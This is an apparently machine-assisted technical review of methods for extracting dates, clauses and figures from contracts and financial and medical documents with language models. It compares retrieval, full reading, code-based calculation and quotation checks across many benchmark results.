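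| Text given to the model | First answer | After the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contract | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Top 20 chunks | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Top 10 chunks | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Retrieval accounts for only part of the firm's headline rise from 74 to 95 per cent. Retrieval, which cut the text to ten chunks, added 7 points, the second prompt 10, a change of model 1 and better instructions 3. If the second prompt is counted first, retrieval adds only 4 points.

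The scoring was also lenient about wrong selections. If a contract had no change-of-control clause and the model returned a related clause, such as one on assignment, the answer still counted as a correct negative.

### Retrieval and full reading with newer models

The strongest models of 2026 no longer gain accuracy from this kind of retrieval. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about long documents, giving them either every page or the three pages that ranked highest in a search. Five models were less accurate when given every page, by 3.4 to 13.3 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference. Only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were more accurate with every page, by 2.8 to 4.3 points.

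These three models gained 5 to 8 points from reading the whole document when it had up to 100 pages, but at most 3.5 points when it was longer. Even the best results from reading the whole document were 2.3 to 4.8 points below the results from reading only the right pages, so a perfect search would still help.

The search found every page needed for 886 (85 per cent) of the 1,039 questions that did not involve charts. Strong models lost accuracy only on the other 153. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than when it was given only the right pages, even when the three pages retrieved included all of them, presumably because of the irrelevant pages.

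Smaller models can also do better with the full text. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared full reading with retrieval on 324 pairs of answers from two small models. Full reading got 73.1 per cent right and retrieval 65.4 per cent. Only full reading was right in 52 cases, and only retrieval in 27. A system that always picked the better method would have got about 81 per cent right, but it would need a way to tell which one to use.

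Other comparisons have produced conflicting results, and *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes the recent literature as contradictory. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in models, document length and search quality.

The usual argument for retrieval is that it costs less, and it does save money when there are few fields or the document is very long. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reviews research in which reading the full document was generally more accurate but much more expensive. That comparison holds for a single question, but extraction involves many questions about the same document. Ten of Addleshaw Goddard's chunks contain about 8,750 tokens, a third of an average custody agreement in the JPMorgan study. Retrieving ten chunks separately for each of CUAD's 41 categories would send the model about 359,000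 tokens in total, while a single prompt with the whole agreement and all the questions would take about 27,000.

### Searching in several rounds

A model can also search repeatedly, using what it has read to decide what to look for next. In the custody agreement, the first search finds clause 2, which counts three years from the effective date. A second search, for "effective date", finds clause 1. But neither clause mentions an amendment, so the model has to search for one without a cue in the text.

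Tamang and colleagues built a system of this kind for the Gujarat accounts. The model could view an outline, search for words and read any range of lines. Unlike a search over fixed chunks, this let it read upwards from a figure to the header with the unit. In a trial run, one question required the difference between two amounts 47 lines apart. Embedding search never supplied both, and the model correctly declined to answer. With the new system, the model found both and subtracted one from the other.

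The system answered 58.8 per cent of the 51 questions correctly. The same model scored 27.5 per cent when it used embedding search instead and could search just as often, so repeated searching did not make up for an unsuitable search method.

The new system beat a single BM25 search by only four questions, which could easily be chance, and it cost 5.8 cents a question compared with 2.0. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves. They added some after an earlier version with 25 questions showed no significant differences, and they acknowledge they knew the additions covered areas where searching by chunks is weak.

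### Searching by writing code

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, go further and keep the document out of the model's prompt altogether. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python programming environment. At first the model receives only a description of it, such as its length and opening words. It then works in a loop:

1. The model writes code to search the text, split it or print part of it.
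2. The software runs the code and returns a shortened version of anything it prints.
3. If a piece needs careful reading, the code sends it to another language model and stores the answer.
4. The model writes more code until it has a final answer.

For a schedule of funds, the code could split the list into pieces, have a model extract the names from each piece and join the results. Because the code assembles the answer, the list can be longer than the model could write in one response.

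The researchers tested this design with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5 mini to read the pieces. One task was to answer questions using 1,000 documents. Another, OOLONG, required the model to classify nearly every entry in a long text and combine the results, and a harder version required it to compare pairs of entries. Scores are in per cent, with the average cost per question in US dollars:

| Method | 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG pairs (32,000 tokens) |
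|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated BM25 searches | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Summarising in stages | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Code, without other models | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Code that calls other models | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

Most of the benefit in finding facts in the 1,000 documents came from searching them with code. Calling other models added only 3 points and doubled the cost. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 per cent with GPT-5 when the documents were in a file. Calling other models mattered more on OOLONG, where the answer depended on almost every line and keyword searches were not enough.

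Costs varied widely between runs. The typical run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few were much more expensive because the model struggled to find an answer. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab warn that the number of calls to other models could grow out of control. The model must also write reliable code. Qwen3-Coder made many more programming errors than GPT-5, and its OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 per cent when the models it called could also write code and call other models.

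None of these tasks involved contracts. The gains may also be smaller now, because newer models handle long inputs better than GPT-5 did. The closest evidence on extraction comes from the LlamaIndex benchmark, where coding agents were much better at long tables than the models prompted directly.

### Effects on the four kinds of error

*Wrong selection.* Retrieval can remove competing values, but it can also put them side by side. The AI company Seekr tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both released in 2024. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports these results:

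| Statements given to the model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The right one and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

With similar years added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer, although both still had the right statement. Accuracy fell much further in the last row, mostly because searches selected the wrong statement. That row also includes only the questions the models answered, so accuracy over all 80 may have been even lower.

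*FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct figure can come from the wrong passage, because company filings repeat similar facts across sections and years.

A company that knows which contract it is processing can restrict the search to that file. This is harder if the software has to identify the contract from a question. Keisha and colleagues matched questions to file names automatically, but for CUAD they found the right file for only 80 of 194 questions and no match for the rest.

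Restricting the search doesn't help the model distinguish between similar dates in the same passage. In the Addleshaw Goddard test, most of the false effective dates were the date of the agreement. A clearer definition of the field in the prompt reduced these errors.

*Fabrication.* The evidence is mixed. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises LaRA, a 2025 benchmark that compared retrieval with full reading on 11 models. Models were better at refusing questions the documents could not answer with retrieval, and better at reasoning and comparison with full reading. This fits Roig's finding that most models fabricate more as inputs get longer. But on the Gujarat accounts, Gemini answered four of the five unanswerable questions when it searched by embeddings and two when it used BM25. A search always returns its top passages, even when none is relevant, and a model may take a value from one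 of them.

Omission is the error that retrieval is most likely to make worse, especially for lists. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) tested five models on filling in tables from long documents. Retrieval lowered the scores of all five on legal and academic documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 on the legal documents fell from 49.7 to 22.1 per cent. On financial documents, two models improved by 3 to 4 points and the other three did slightly worse.

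A null applies only to the chunks the model received, as it does when a document is read in pieces. Confirming that a value is absent from the whole contract requires reading the full text or searching it exhaustively. A model can still overlook text when the input is shorter. Raini and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed many fairly obvious clauses in the ten chunks it received.

*Derivation errors.* A shorter prompt can make a calculation easier, as it did when Du and colleagues had models recite the evidence and then answer from that alone. But a shorter prompt doesn't help if the search misses the amendment to the custody agreement. On the nine Gujarat questions that required a calculation, Gemini got three right with BM25 and four when it could search and read the accounts in several rounds.

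## Leaving the calculation to code

A program that can add three years to a date correctly will do so every time, which no language model can guarantee. In some systems, therefore, the model reads the dates and periods from the document, and ordinary code does the calculation. This extract-then-compute design prevents most arithmetic mistakes, but the result still depends on the facts the model extracts.

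### Splitting the work

For the invented custody agreement, the schema would no longer ask for the end of the term. It would ask for the facts that determine it:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the term | 1 April 2019 | Clause 1 |
| Initial term | 3 years | Clause 2 |
| Extensions | 18 months | Amendment No. 1 |
| Notice period | 60 days | Clause 3 |

The model should extract each period in the units the contract uses. If it converted eighteen months to 540 days, the program would add the days correctly but end the term about eight days early.

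A short program can do the rest:

```
function end_of_term(first_day, term, extensions):
    if first_day is null:  return null, "no start date"
    if term is null:       return null, "no length for the term"
    if any extension is null:
        return null, "extension of unknown length"

    months = term + sum of extensions     (in calendar months)
    next   = add_months(first_day, months)
    return next − 1 day

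function add_months(date, n):
    m     = 12 × date.year + (date.month − 1) + n
    year  = whole part of m / 12
    month = remainder of m / 12, plus 1
    if that month has a day number date.day:
        return that day
    return the first day of the following month
```

For the custody agreement, the program adds 54 months to 1 April 2019 to get 1 October 2023, then subtracts a day to get 30 September. It subtracts another 60 days to get 1 August, the last day for notice.

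The last line of the program deals with month ends. Suppose a six-month term starts on 31 August 2022. February has no 31st, so the program moves forward to 1 March 2023 and subtracts a day, which ends the term on 28 February. If it moved back to 28 February before subtracting the day, the term would end on the 27th, a day too soon.

When a fact is missing, the program returns null and identifies which one, so a reviewer knows which clause to look for. But it can't detect an amendment that the model overlooked. The list of extensions would then be empty, as it would be for a contract that was never amended, and the program would return 31 March 2022 without a warning.

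### Choosing the date rules

Standard date software does not settle these questions, because different products follow different rules. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) gives the example of adding two years to 29 February 2004. Java's date library returns 28 February 2006, while the date program in Coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools, returns 1 March 2006. Python's datetime module doesn't support adding months.

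The researchers define three ways to handle a date that doesn't exist. A program can round down to the last day of the month, round up to the first day of the next month, or stop with an error. Stopping is the safest choice when a lawyer should decide, and the researchers' software library includes it as an option.

The result also depends on when the program rounds. Adding one year and one month to 29 February 2020 gives 29 March 2021 if the program rounds only after adding both. If it rounds up after each addition, adding the year gives 1 March 2021, and adding the month then gives 1 April 2021.

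The right rule depends on the applicable law. Monat and colleagues note that French civil procedure rounds deadlines down, while some acts of the European Communities count a month as 30 days. *Closing the Loop* (2026) sets out the German rule as code that skips the day of the event, adds the period, rounds down, and then shifts the result to a working day. A developer has to choose the rule for each kind of document, because a program will consistently apply whichever rule it is given, even if it is wrong.

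Some tools developers give models are too simple for contracts. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests models with three date tools, which add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the day of the week. None of them adds calendar months. A model with only these tools would have to convert the eighteen-month extension into days itself, and it could get the number wrong.

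### JPMorgan's system for fund contracts

The 2024 study by Watson and colleagues is an early example of leaving contract date calculations to code. They collected 17,831 contracts from 23 years of US regulatory filings and built a system called LAW to answer questions about them, such as when all the contracts with a certain custodian end.

In LAW, the language model writes a short Python program that calls purpose-built tools. Unlike in the custody example above, these tools not only do the calculation but also read the dates. Before running the program, the software checks that it is valid and that every tool it calls exists. If the program fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

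The tool for dates combines text-matching rules, code that reads the layout of web pages and a small language model trained to mark passages. It distinguishes the signing date, the effective date of the current version and the effective date of the original version, which the paper calls the master date. Another tool finds the length of the term and adds it to the effective date. A tool for parties searches for known names, allowing for small spelling differences.

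The researchers compared LAW with gpt-3.5-turbo alone, using a set of 720 questions. For questions about dates and parties, they gave the unaided model four relevant contracts. The table shows the percentage of correct results:

| What the question asked for | gpt-3.5-turbo alone | LAW |
|---|---|---|
| Termination dates | 2.5 | 95.4 |
| Names of the parties | 16.3 | 100.0 |
| Master dates | 36.2 | 93.3 |
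| Original agreements | 65.4 | 100.0 |
| Every contract of a fund, trust or custodian | 71.8 | 94.4 |

Watson and colleagues attribute most of the unaided model's errors on termination dates to invented dates, and describe its "near-compulsion to conjure fictional dates". The model was also weak at finding master dates, so it often lacked a correct date to calculate from.

LAW's scores measure whether the model chose and combined the tools correctly, which is all the researchers say they wanted to test. The scores don't show that LAW's dates are true, because the reference answers came from scripts that the researchers wrote by hand and that used the same tools as LAW. If the date tool returned a signing date as the effective date, the script and LAW would both produce the same wrong termination date, and LAW would get credit for it, while the unaided model would lose credit for returning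 the true date.

The paper also describes the calculation in two ways. In its section on tools, the term is added to the contract's effective date, but in its discussion of the results, the term is added to the master date. For an agreement first signed in 2005 and restated in 2015 with a new three-year term, the two methods would give end dates ten years apart. Since the scripts share the tools, we can't tell from the scores which method is right.

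The only check against people was a small pilot on shorter contracts, which the researchers say gave comparable results. The unaided model is also long out of date, and most of the contracts were too long for its context window, so a current model would be a much stronger baseline.

### Testing the design on legal deadlines

*Time as Structure*, a study from Leiden University published in August 2026, compares the two approaches more directly. In one, a model reads a document and answers a question about a deadline. In the other, a model extracts the dated facts, and a program called the engine calculates the deadline. The study tests the calculation, the extraction and the complete system separately, so errors can be traced to their source.

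The extracted facts form a graph. Each point is a dated fact, and each link records how one date depends on another, such as "three months after". The link stores the period in calendar months, so if someone corrects the starting date, the engine can recalculate every date that depends on it.

#### Calculation with the facts supplied

The first test had 210 artificial problems, with many dates near month ends and leap days. Some asked whether an action met a deadline. Others changed the first date in a chain, so that all the later dates had to change as well. The table shows the percentage of problems that each method got completely right, for a selection of the seven types:

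| Type of problem | Engine | Crude date arithmetic | Gemma 4 E4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period in digits | 100 | 50 | 67 | 63 |
| Period in words | 100 | 70 | 57 | 40 |
| Vague period, such as "a fortnight" | 100 | 67 | 47 | 23 |
| Chain of three dates, one document | 100 | 20 | 97 | 3 |
| All 210 problems | 100 | 41 | 78 | 20 |

The engine's perfect score is unsurprising, because the correct answers came from the same calendar arithmetic and the facts were easy to read. The score mainly shows that the engine handles awkward dates as intended, so the models' results are more informative. Gemma handled long chains well but often failed when the period was written in words, and Llama did worse overall than crude arithmetic applied to the right starting date.

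#### Extraction from 41 contracts

The second test used real contracts. The researchers tried a language model and an older rule-based system, and checked every link that had enough information for a calculation:

| | Rule-based system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a usable calendar date | 486 | 95 |
| Links between facts | 11 | 92 |
| Links complete enough to calculate | 9 | 10 |
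| Links that were correct | 1 | 3 |

The rule-based system found far more dates than the language model but hardly any links between them. The language model found 92 links, but 31 of them had no date at either end.

All three of the model's correct links came from sentences that named the starting event beside the period, such as a duty to notify within one month after the agreement enters into force. Clause 2 of the custody agreement also does this, counting three years from the effective date. The amendment is harder because it extends the term by eighteen months without naming a date to count from.

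The researchers conclude that the model usually failed by choosing the wrong starting event, or anchor. But their detailed list labels only one of its seven failures as a wrong anchor. It labels the other six as spurious, meaning that the link didn't correspond to a real calculation in the contract, though some of these also involve a bad anchor. In one, the model counted a five-year renewal from the date of signature. In another, it treated a notice period for withdrawal as if it fixed a date. The model nearly always read the periods correctly but attached them to the wrong thing.

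#### Seven tribunal rulings

The third test used six judgments of the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal. One judgment involved two statutes, so there were seven rulings on whether a claim was in time. An employee normally has three months to bring a claim, counting the day of dismissal as the first day. Contacting Acas, the state conciliation service, pauses this period until Acas issues a certificate, and the employee then has at least another month.

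Suppose an employer dismisses someone on 10 March. The ordinary deadline is 9 June. If the employee contacts Acas on 1 June and gets the certificate on 1 July, the 30-day pause moves the deadline to 9 July, but the guaranteed month moves it on to 1 August.

When given facts that people had checked, the engine agreed with six of the seven rulings and matched both deadlines the judges stated. In the seventh case, the judgment did not give the conciliation dates that the engine needed.

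The researchers then gave the judgments to four models, after removing the sentences that stated the deadline or whether the claim was in time. GPT-5.4 got only three of the six deadlines exactly right and only three of the seven verdicts right. GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma got no deadline exactly right.

In two of its seven responses, GPT-5.4 also correctly worked out that the claim was late but then concluded that it was in time. The three GPT models contradicted their own working in this way in six of 21 responses, and never in the opposite direction. For a lawyer this is the more dangerous error, because it suggests that an expired claim can still be brought.

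The output format may be part of the cause. The models had to give the verdict before the arithmetic, so they may have given answers that their own arithmetic then contradicted. Putting the verdict last might help, but code avoids the problem altogether by comparing the two dates and producing the verdict from the result.

In a related test, GPT-5.4 answered six questions about each case, such as the deadline, the last day for a valid claim and the number of days late. Its answers conflicted in four of the seven cases when the questions were asked separately. Asking all six together removed the conflicts, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four, so consistent answers can still be wrong. A company that extracts a contract's end date and notice deadline in separate requests risks similar conflicts, whereas code can calculate both from one set of facts.

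#### The complete system

The researchers next ran the system without human help. They used two models to extract the facts from two versions of each judgment, which gave 28 attempts. The engine returned an answer in 14. In the other 14, it abstained and reported the cause each time.

Most of the required dates were in the extracted facts. The difficulty, which better arithmetic can't solve, was matching the statute's words to the judgment's, for example recognising that "dismissal" referred to the "effective date of termination".

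Of the 14 answers, 12 had the right verdict, but only nine of those also had the right number of days. In one of the other three, the model had mistaken a workplace grievance for the claim and counted from the wrong date. The verdict was right anyway, because the actual claim was late by a wide margin. A test that scored only "in time" or "late" would have missed these errors.

### The 427 altered cases

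Seven rulings are too few to estimate an error rate, so the researchers made 61 versions of each. They moved the dismissal date a day at a time across the point where the claim became late. They moved earlier dates in the story with it so that each version made sense, and left later dates unchanged. About half of the 427 claims were in time.

For this test the researchers used only the two small models, Gemma and Llama:

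| System | Cases answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all 427 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma answering directly | 100% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma extracting, engine calculating | 67% | 90.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama answering directly | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama extracting, engine calculating | 41% | 82.2% | 33.5% |

On the 286 cases that both Gemma systems answered, the system with the engine got 90.2 per cent right, compared with 61.2 per cent for direct answering. But the engine abstained on the other 141 cases. If those abstentions count as errors, the system with the engine did slightly worse overall, at 60.4 per cent compared with 64.6 per cent for direct answering.

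The comparison that matters depends on whether a person handles the cases the system declines to answer. If someone does, a system that declines a third of its cases and is right on nine in ten of the rest is much more useful than one that always answers and is wrong more than a third of the time. Otherwise, the declined cases go unanswered.

A company could also let the model answer directly whenever the engine abstains. Gemma alone got 101 of the 141 cases right where the engine gave no answer. Adding the engine's 258 correct answers makes 359 out of 427, or 84 per cent, well above either method by itself. The researchers didn't test this combination, and the direct answers would still need a warning, because more than a quarter of them were wrong.

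#### Errors among the answers

The system did not always abstain when it extracted the wrong starting date. It had the right date in 234 of the 286 cases it answered, and 98.3 per cent of those verdicts were right. In the other 52, the engine calculated from the wrong date, and about 54 per cent of its verdicts were right, little better than chance.

These figures imply that about 24 of the system's 28 wrong answers came from cases with the wrong starting date. The engine abstained when it found no starting date or several conflicting ones, but it could accept a wrong date if that was the only candidate.

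The engine did have an advantage when the text contradicted itself. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers changed the dismissal date but left other references to the old one. The engine tended to abstain on those cases, while the models answered all of them without mentioning the conflict. The researchers replaced that version because the contradictions made it unfair, but real files contain them too.

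#### How far the results go

The 427 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are versions of only seven rulings. A system that picks the wrong date in one version of a ruling will usually pick the wrong date in the other 60. Scores also varied widely between rulings. On the cases both systems answered, the one with the engine scored at least 98 per cent on five of the seven rulings, but only 41.5 per cent on another. With each ruling weighted equally, it averaged 87.1 per cent and direct answering averaged 66.1 per cent.

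The engine also produced the labels for the altered cases. If one of its rules were wrong, the labels would contain the same mistake and the test wouldn't show it. Only the seven original rulings provide evidence that the rules are legally correct.

The size of the advantage may not carry over to stronger models, since the researchers did not run GPT-5.4 on the altered cases. They also did not test whether the graph was necessary. For a single deadline, a plain list of dates like the one for the custody agreement might work as well.

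The graph was a disadvantage for putting events in order. The system with the engine could answer only 18 to 28 per cent of the questions in one set, because it had found no link between most pairs of events. Direct answering did better. The task involved no arithmetic for the code to improve, but the system still had to extract the facts.

### Current models with code tools

Strong models now need less help with simple date arithmetic. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 hardly ever miscounted the days between two events. Code would therefore correct few errors in a single short calculation, though it still gives the same answer on every run.

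Code still makes a clear difference when there is a lot to calculate. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about the results of trading strategies, such as the number of trades or the largest fall in value. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 90 per cent right when they could write and run code. Without it, the best score was 73 per cent. The gap was generally wider on harder questions. On the hardest, models scored 50 to 70 per cent with code and 20 to 68 per cent without it. Opus 4.7 was the exception, because without code it got 68 per cent of the hard questions right and 51 per cent of the medium ones.

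Tools can help models with more than calculation. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, tools raised the score of every model, by as much as 29.9 points. The four models whose tool use the researchers examined used the tools mainly to look things up, especially in the government's database of laws, and did calculations in only 9 to 28 per cent of the tasks.

#### Medical calculators

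Calculating medical scores from patient notes is the closest recent parallel to extracting contract dates. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of 55 medical calculators. The software tested each program on eight examples and sent any failures back for repair. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read the values from each patient's notes, and the programs calculated the results.

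This system got 86.7 per cent of 1,100 test cases right. That was 24 percentage points better than the best result from prompting a model with one worked example, and 17 points better than the result from training the small model to give the answer itself.

The small model extracted 97.5 per cent of the individual values correctly. The calculators need about six values each, so if the errors were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be

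0.975⁶ ≈ 86%

This is almost the same as the system's final accuracy, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from reading the notes. The match is only rough evidence, because errors tend to cluster and some wrong values don't change the result. But Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the errors themselves, which were mostly in extraction and answer format.

The improvement would probably be smaller for contracts. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audits the original version of this benchmark and argues that it mainly tests whether a model remembers formulas and can do precise decimal arithmetic. With a contract, adding the periods is simple once the model has found the right ones.

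The eight examples used for testing are also a weak safeguard, because Zhong and colleagues chose them at random and acknowledge that they may not cover every branch of a program. For contract dates, a developer should deliberately include awkward cases, such as a term that starts on 29 February or an amendment with no stated length.

#### Financial filings

Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, classified the errors that DeepSeek-V3 made on 1,147 questions about company filings. They compared a simple baseline with a system in which the model searched repeatedly and wrote Python code for the calculations:

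| Type of error | Baseline | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Wrong value extracted | 120 | 79 |
| Wrong formula or logic | 85 | 51 |
| Values in several tables | 76 | 77 |
| Misunderstood terms | 47 | 34 |

The researchers credit the code with removing 88 per cent of the arithmetic errors, but another of their tests suggests a smaller effect. When they had the full system reason in words instead of writing code, its accuracy fell from 76.8 to 73.1 per cent, or by about 42 questions. Step-by-step reasoning, better searches and checks on the answers must have prevented many of the other errors.

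In one example from Shu and colleagues, a model had to calculate the compound annual growth rate of a company's operating expenses, which rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million in two years. The correct answer is about 6.25 per cent. Without code, the model divided the total growth by two and answered 6.45 per cent. Its arithmetic was correct but its formula was wrong, so a program using the same formula would also have returned 6.45 per cent. Shu and colleagues nevertheless call this an arithmetic error.

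*From Scores to Steps* (2025) found the same pattern in medical calculations. Running code reduced arithmetic errors by about 83 per cent but errors in extracting values by only 21 per cent.

### Correct sums from the wrong facts

Code can make a bad answer more convincing. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (Godara and Gupta, 2026) describes a system that selects a passage from a scanned document, has a model write an arithmetic expression and evaluates the expression in code. In one case, the question was about a spreading virus, but the system solved a problem about potted flowers. The conversion to text had merged the virus story with another block, so the system never considered it.

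The system gave both the right answer and the right passage in only 8.6 per cent of 1,730 test cases, perhaps partly because it relied mainly on GPT-4o mini, an old model. In a separate run on simpler documents, with Claude Opus 5, 92.2 per cent of the answers were right. Godara and Gupta changed too much between the two runs to say what made the difference, but the code did the arithmetic in both.

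Better models also struggle when they must find the numbers in a large collection. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. In March 2026, coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 34.1 per cent. Giving them a cleaner conversion of the documents, made with Databricks' own software, raised their scores by an average of 16 per cent in relative terms. The agents could already run code, so this gain came from better input.

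Models don't always use a calculator well when they have one. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), models had to find a patient's data in a database and choose a medical calculator themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 33.9 per cent of the calculations right, and the models tended to avoid the tools. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 (46.4 compared with 43.5), even though it used a calculator only about twice per question and GPT-5.5 used one about eight times. If the software runs the calculation whenever the facts are complete, the model at least doesn't have to decide whether to use a calculator.

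Leaving the calculation to code also makes the result easier to check. A reviewer of the custody agreement can compare the start date, the term and the extension with their clauses, and doesn't have to redo the sum. But this doesn't reveal facts the model missed. When a legal professional checked the tool from *Time as Structure* on three immigration documents, all 18 extracted entries were correct, but six relevant dates were missing. The tool's own check for missing dates flagged only two of the six. The tool had also counted one deadline from the date of a decision, although the deadline legally runs from the date the person was notified.

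Sometimes careful reading can't settle the starting date. In one of the tribunal cases, the time limit ran from the end of a continuing series of acts, and the parties could reasonably disagree about when the series ended. All four models chose a date 206 days from the tribunal's. The appeal court said the choice was open to the tribunal, so another date might have been too. When the extracted facts contain conflicting starting dates, the tool lists each one with the deadline it would produce and leaves the decision to a lawyer.

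## Checking answers against the source and allowing no answer

Code that calculates a date can't detect facts that the model extracted wrongly, so the facts need their own checks. A program can test whether a value occurs in the document, is one of the candidates, and fits the other values. A second model or a person can interpret the text. When a value fails a check, the system can withhold it and flag it for review.

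Here is how the three programmed tests would treat some possible answers for the invented custody agreement:

| Answer | Does a genuine quotation contain it? | Is it a candidate in the text? | Does it fit the other dates? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date: 1 April 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Effective date: 12 March 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong selection |
| Renewed term: one year | No | No | Yes | Fabrication |
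| Parties: two of the five | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Omission |
| End of term: 30 September 2023 | No | No | Yes | Correct |
| End of term: 31 March 2022 | No | No | Yes | Derivation error |

### Requiring a quotation

For this check, the schema requires a quotation beside each value. A program searches the document for the quotation, then searches the quotation for the value. It needs both steps because a model could invent a renewed term of one year and still quote clause 3 accurately.

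Checking that a quotation appears in the document and contains the extracted value catches fabrications. It doesn't catch a signature date entered as the effective date, because the model can quote "The parties sign this Agreement on 12 March 2019", which is genuine and contains the date. Someone has to notice that the sentence is about signing. The check also rejects the correct end date of the extended term, because no sentence in the agreement contains it. For a date that has to be calculated, the system should instead ask for quotations that give the start date, the term and the extension. The check doesn't cover omissions or nulls, because they have no quotation to check.

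Models miscount positions in a text, so *Attributable by Construction* (2026) has the model copy out the words and uses a program to find them in the source. The program tries an exact match first and then a close one, which is needed because models don't always copy exactly. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the description of the crime from Slovak criminal verdicts. Of 100 extracts they compared with the source, only 26 were identical, but another 71 were at least 95 per cent similar. Their software then stored the matching words from the verdict in place of each extract.

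Text that appears in the source can still be the wrong passage. On 400 verdicts, the model returned a description for 98.75 per cent, but only 91.75 per cent closely matched the description law students had marked. Close matching is also too lenient for checking dates and amounts.

In the largest trial of this test, *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026), a model filled in fields such as mature size and toxicity from short descriptions of about 410,000 species of plants, aquatic life and exotic pets. Of 10.8 million possible values, the software rejected 9.5 per cent because the supporting quotation wasn't in the description. The model abstained on another 37.5 per cent. A later check of the saved records that included a quotation found its exact words in the description for only 90 per cent, although the filter should have removed the rest. Another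 language model had written the descriptions, so even a genuine quotation could repeat a false statement.

A quotation may also support only part of an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Another model judged whether the quotations supported each claim in full, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators. A selection of the results:

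| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the unsupported details were additions to what the quotation said. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised starting aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the text the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched that text for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1 per cent. A single date has fewer details to support than a sentence of medical advice, so the gap between answer and quotation should be smaller in extraction.

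Wrong selections are harder to rule out. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested extraction from invoices and advertising orders. On the advertising orders, 98.0 per cent of the values Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted were on the page, but only 63.7 per cent were correct. Part of the gap may be due to the researchers having fitted the forms to a common list of fields, which turned the start of a campaign into the "issue date".

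The quotation test also depends on the accuracy of the converted text. If a scan turns 2019 into 2018, the test accepts the wrong year and rejects the correct one.

### Listing the candidates first

A program can list every value of the right type in the document and have the model choose from them, instead of checking a quotation afterwards. The custody agreement has three dates, so the model's answer for the effective date has to be one of those. This prevents invented dates, but a blind guess would still be right one time in three.

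Harris (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Contextual Knowledge Extraction Using Cascading Language Model Chains*, used this method to find patients' dates of birth in 2,327 medical documents. The documents averaged 29 pages and about four dates each, including appointments and relatives' birthdays. A program listed the dates by their pattern, and a small model then named the date of birth. If its answer wasn't on the list, the document went to the next model in a chain. The table shows F1 scores for the best chain, its three members and each member's size in parameters:

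| System | Answer is a date in the document | Answer is the right date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 80.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 88.1 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| All three in a chain | 96.0 | 91.8 |

The chain beat its best member by 5.4 points on finding a date from the document but by only 2.1 on finding the right one, because it passes a document to the next model only if the answer isn't on the list. If the first model gives a sister's date of birth, that date is on the list, so the chain stops without passing the document to the better models.

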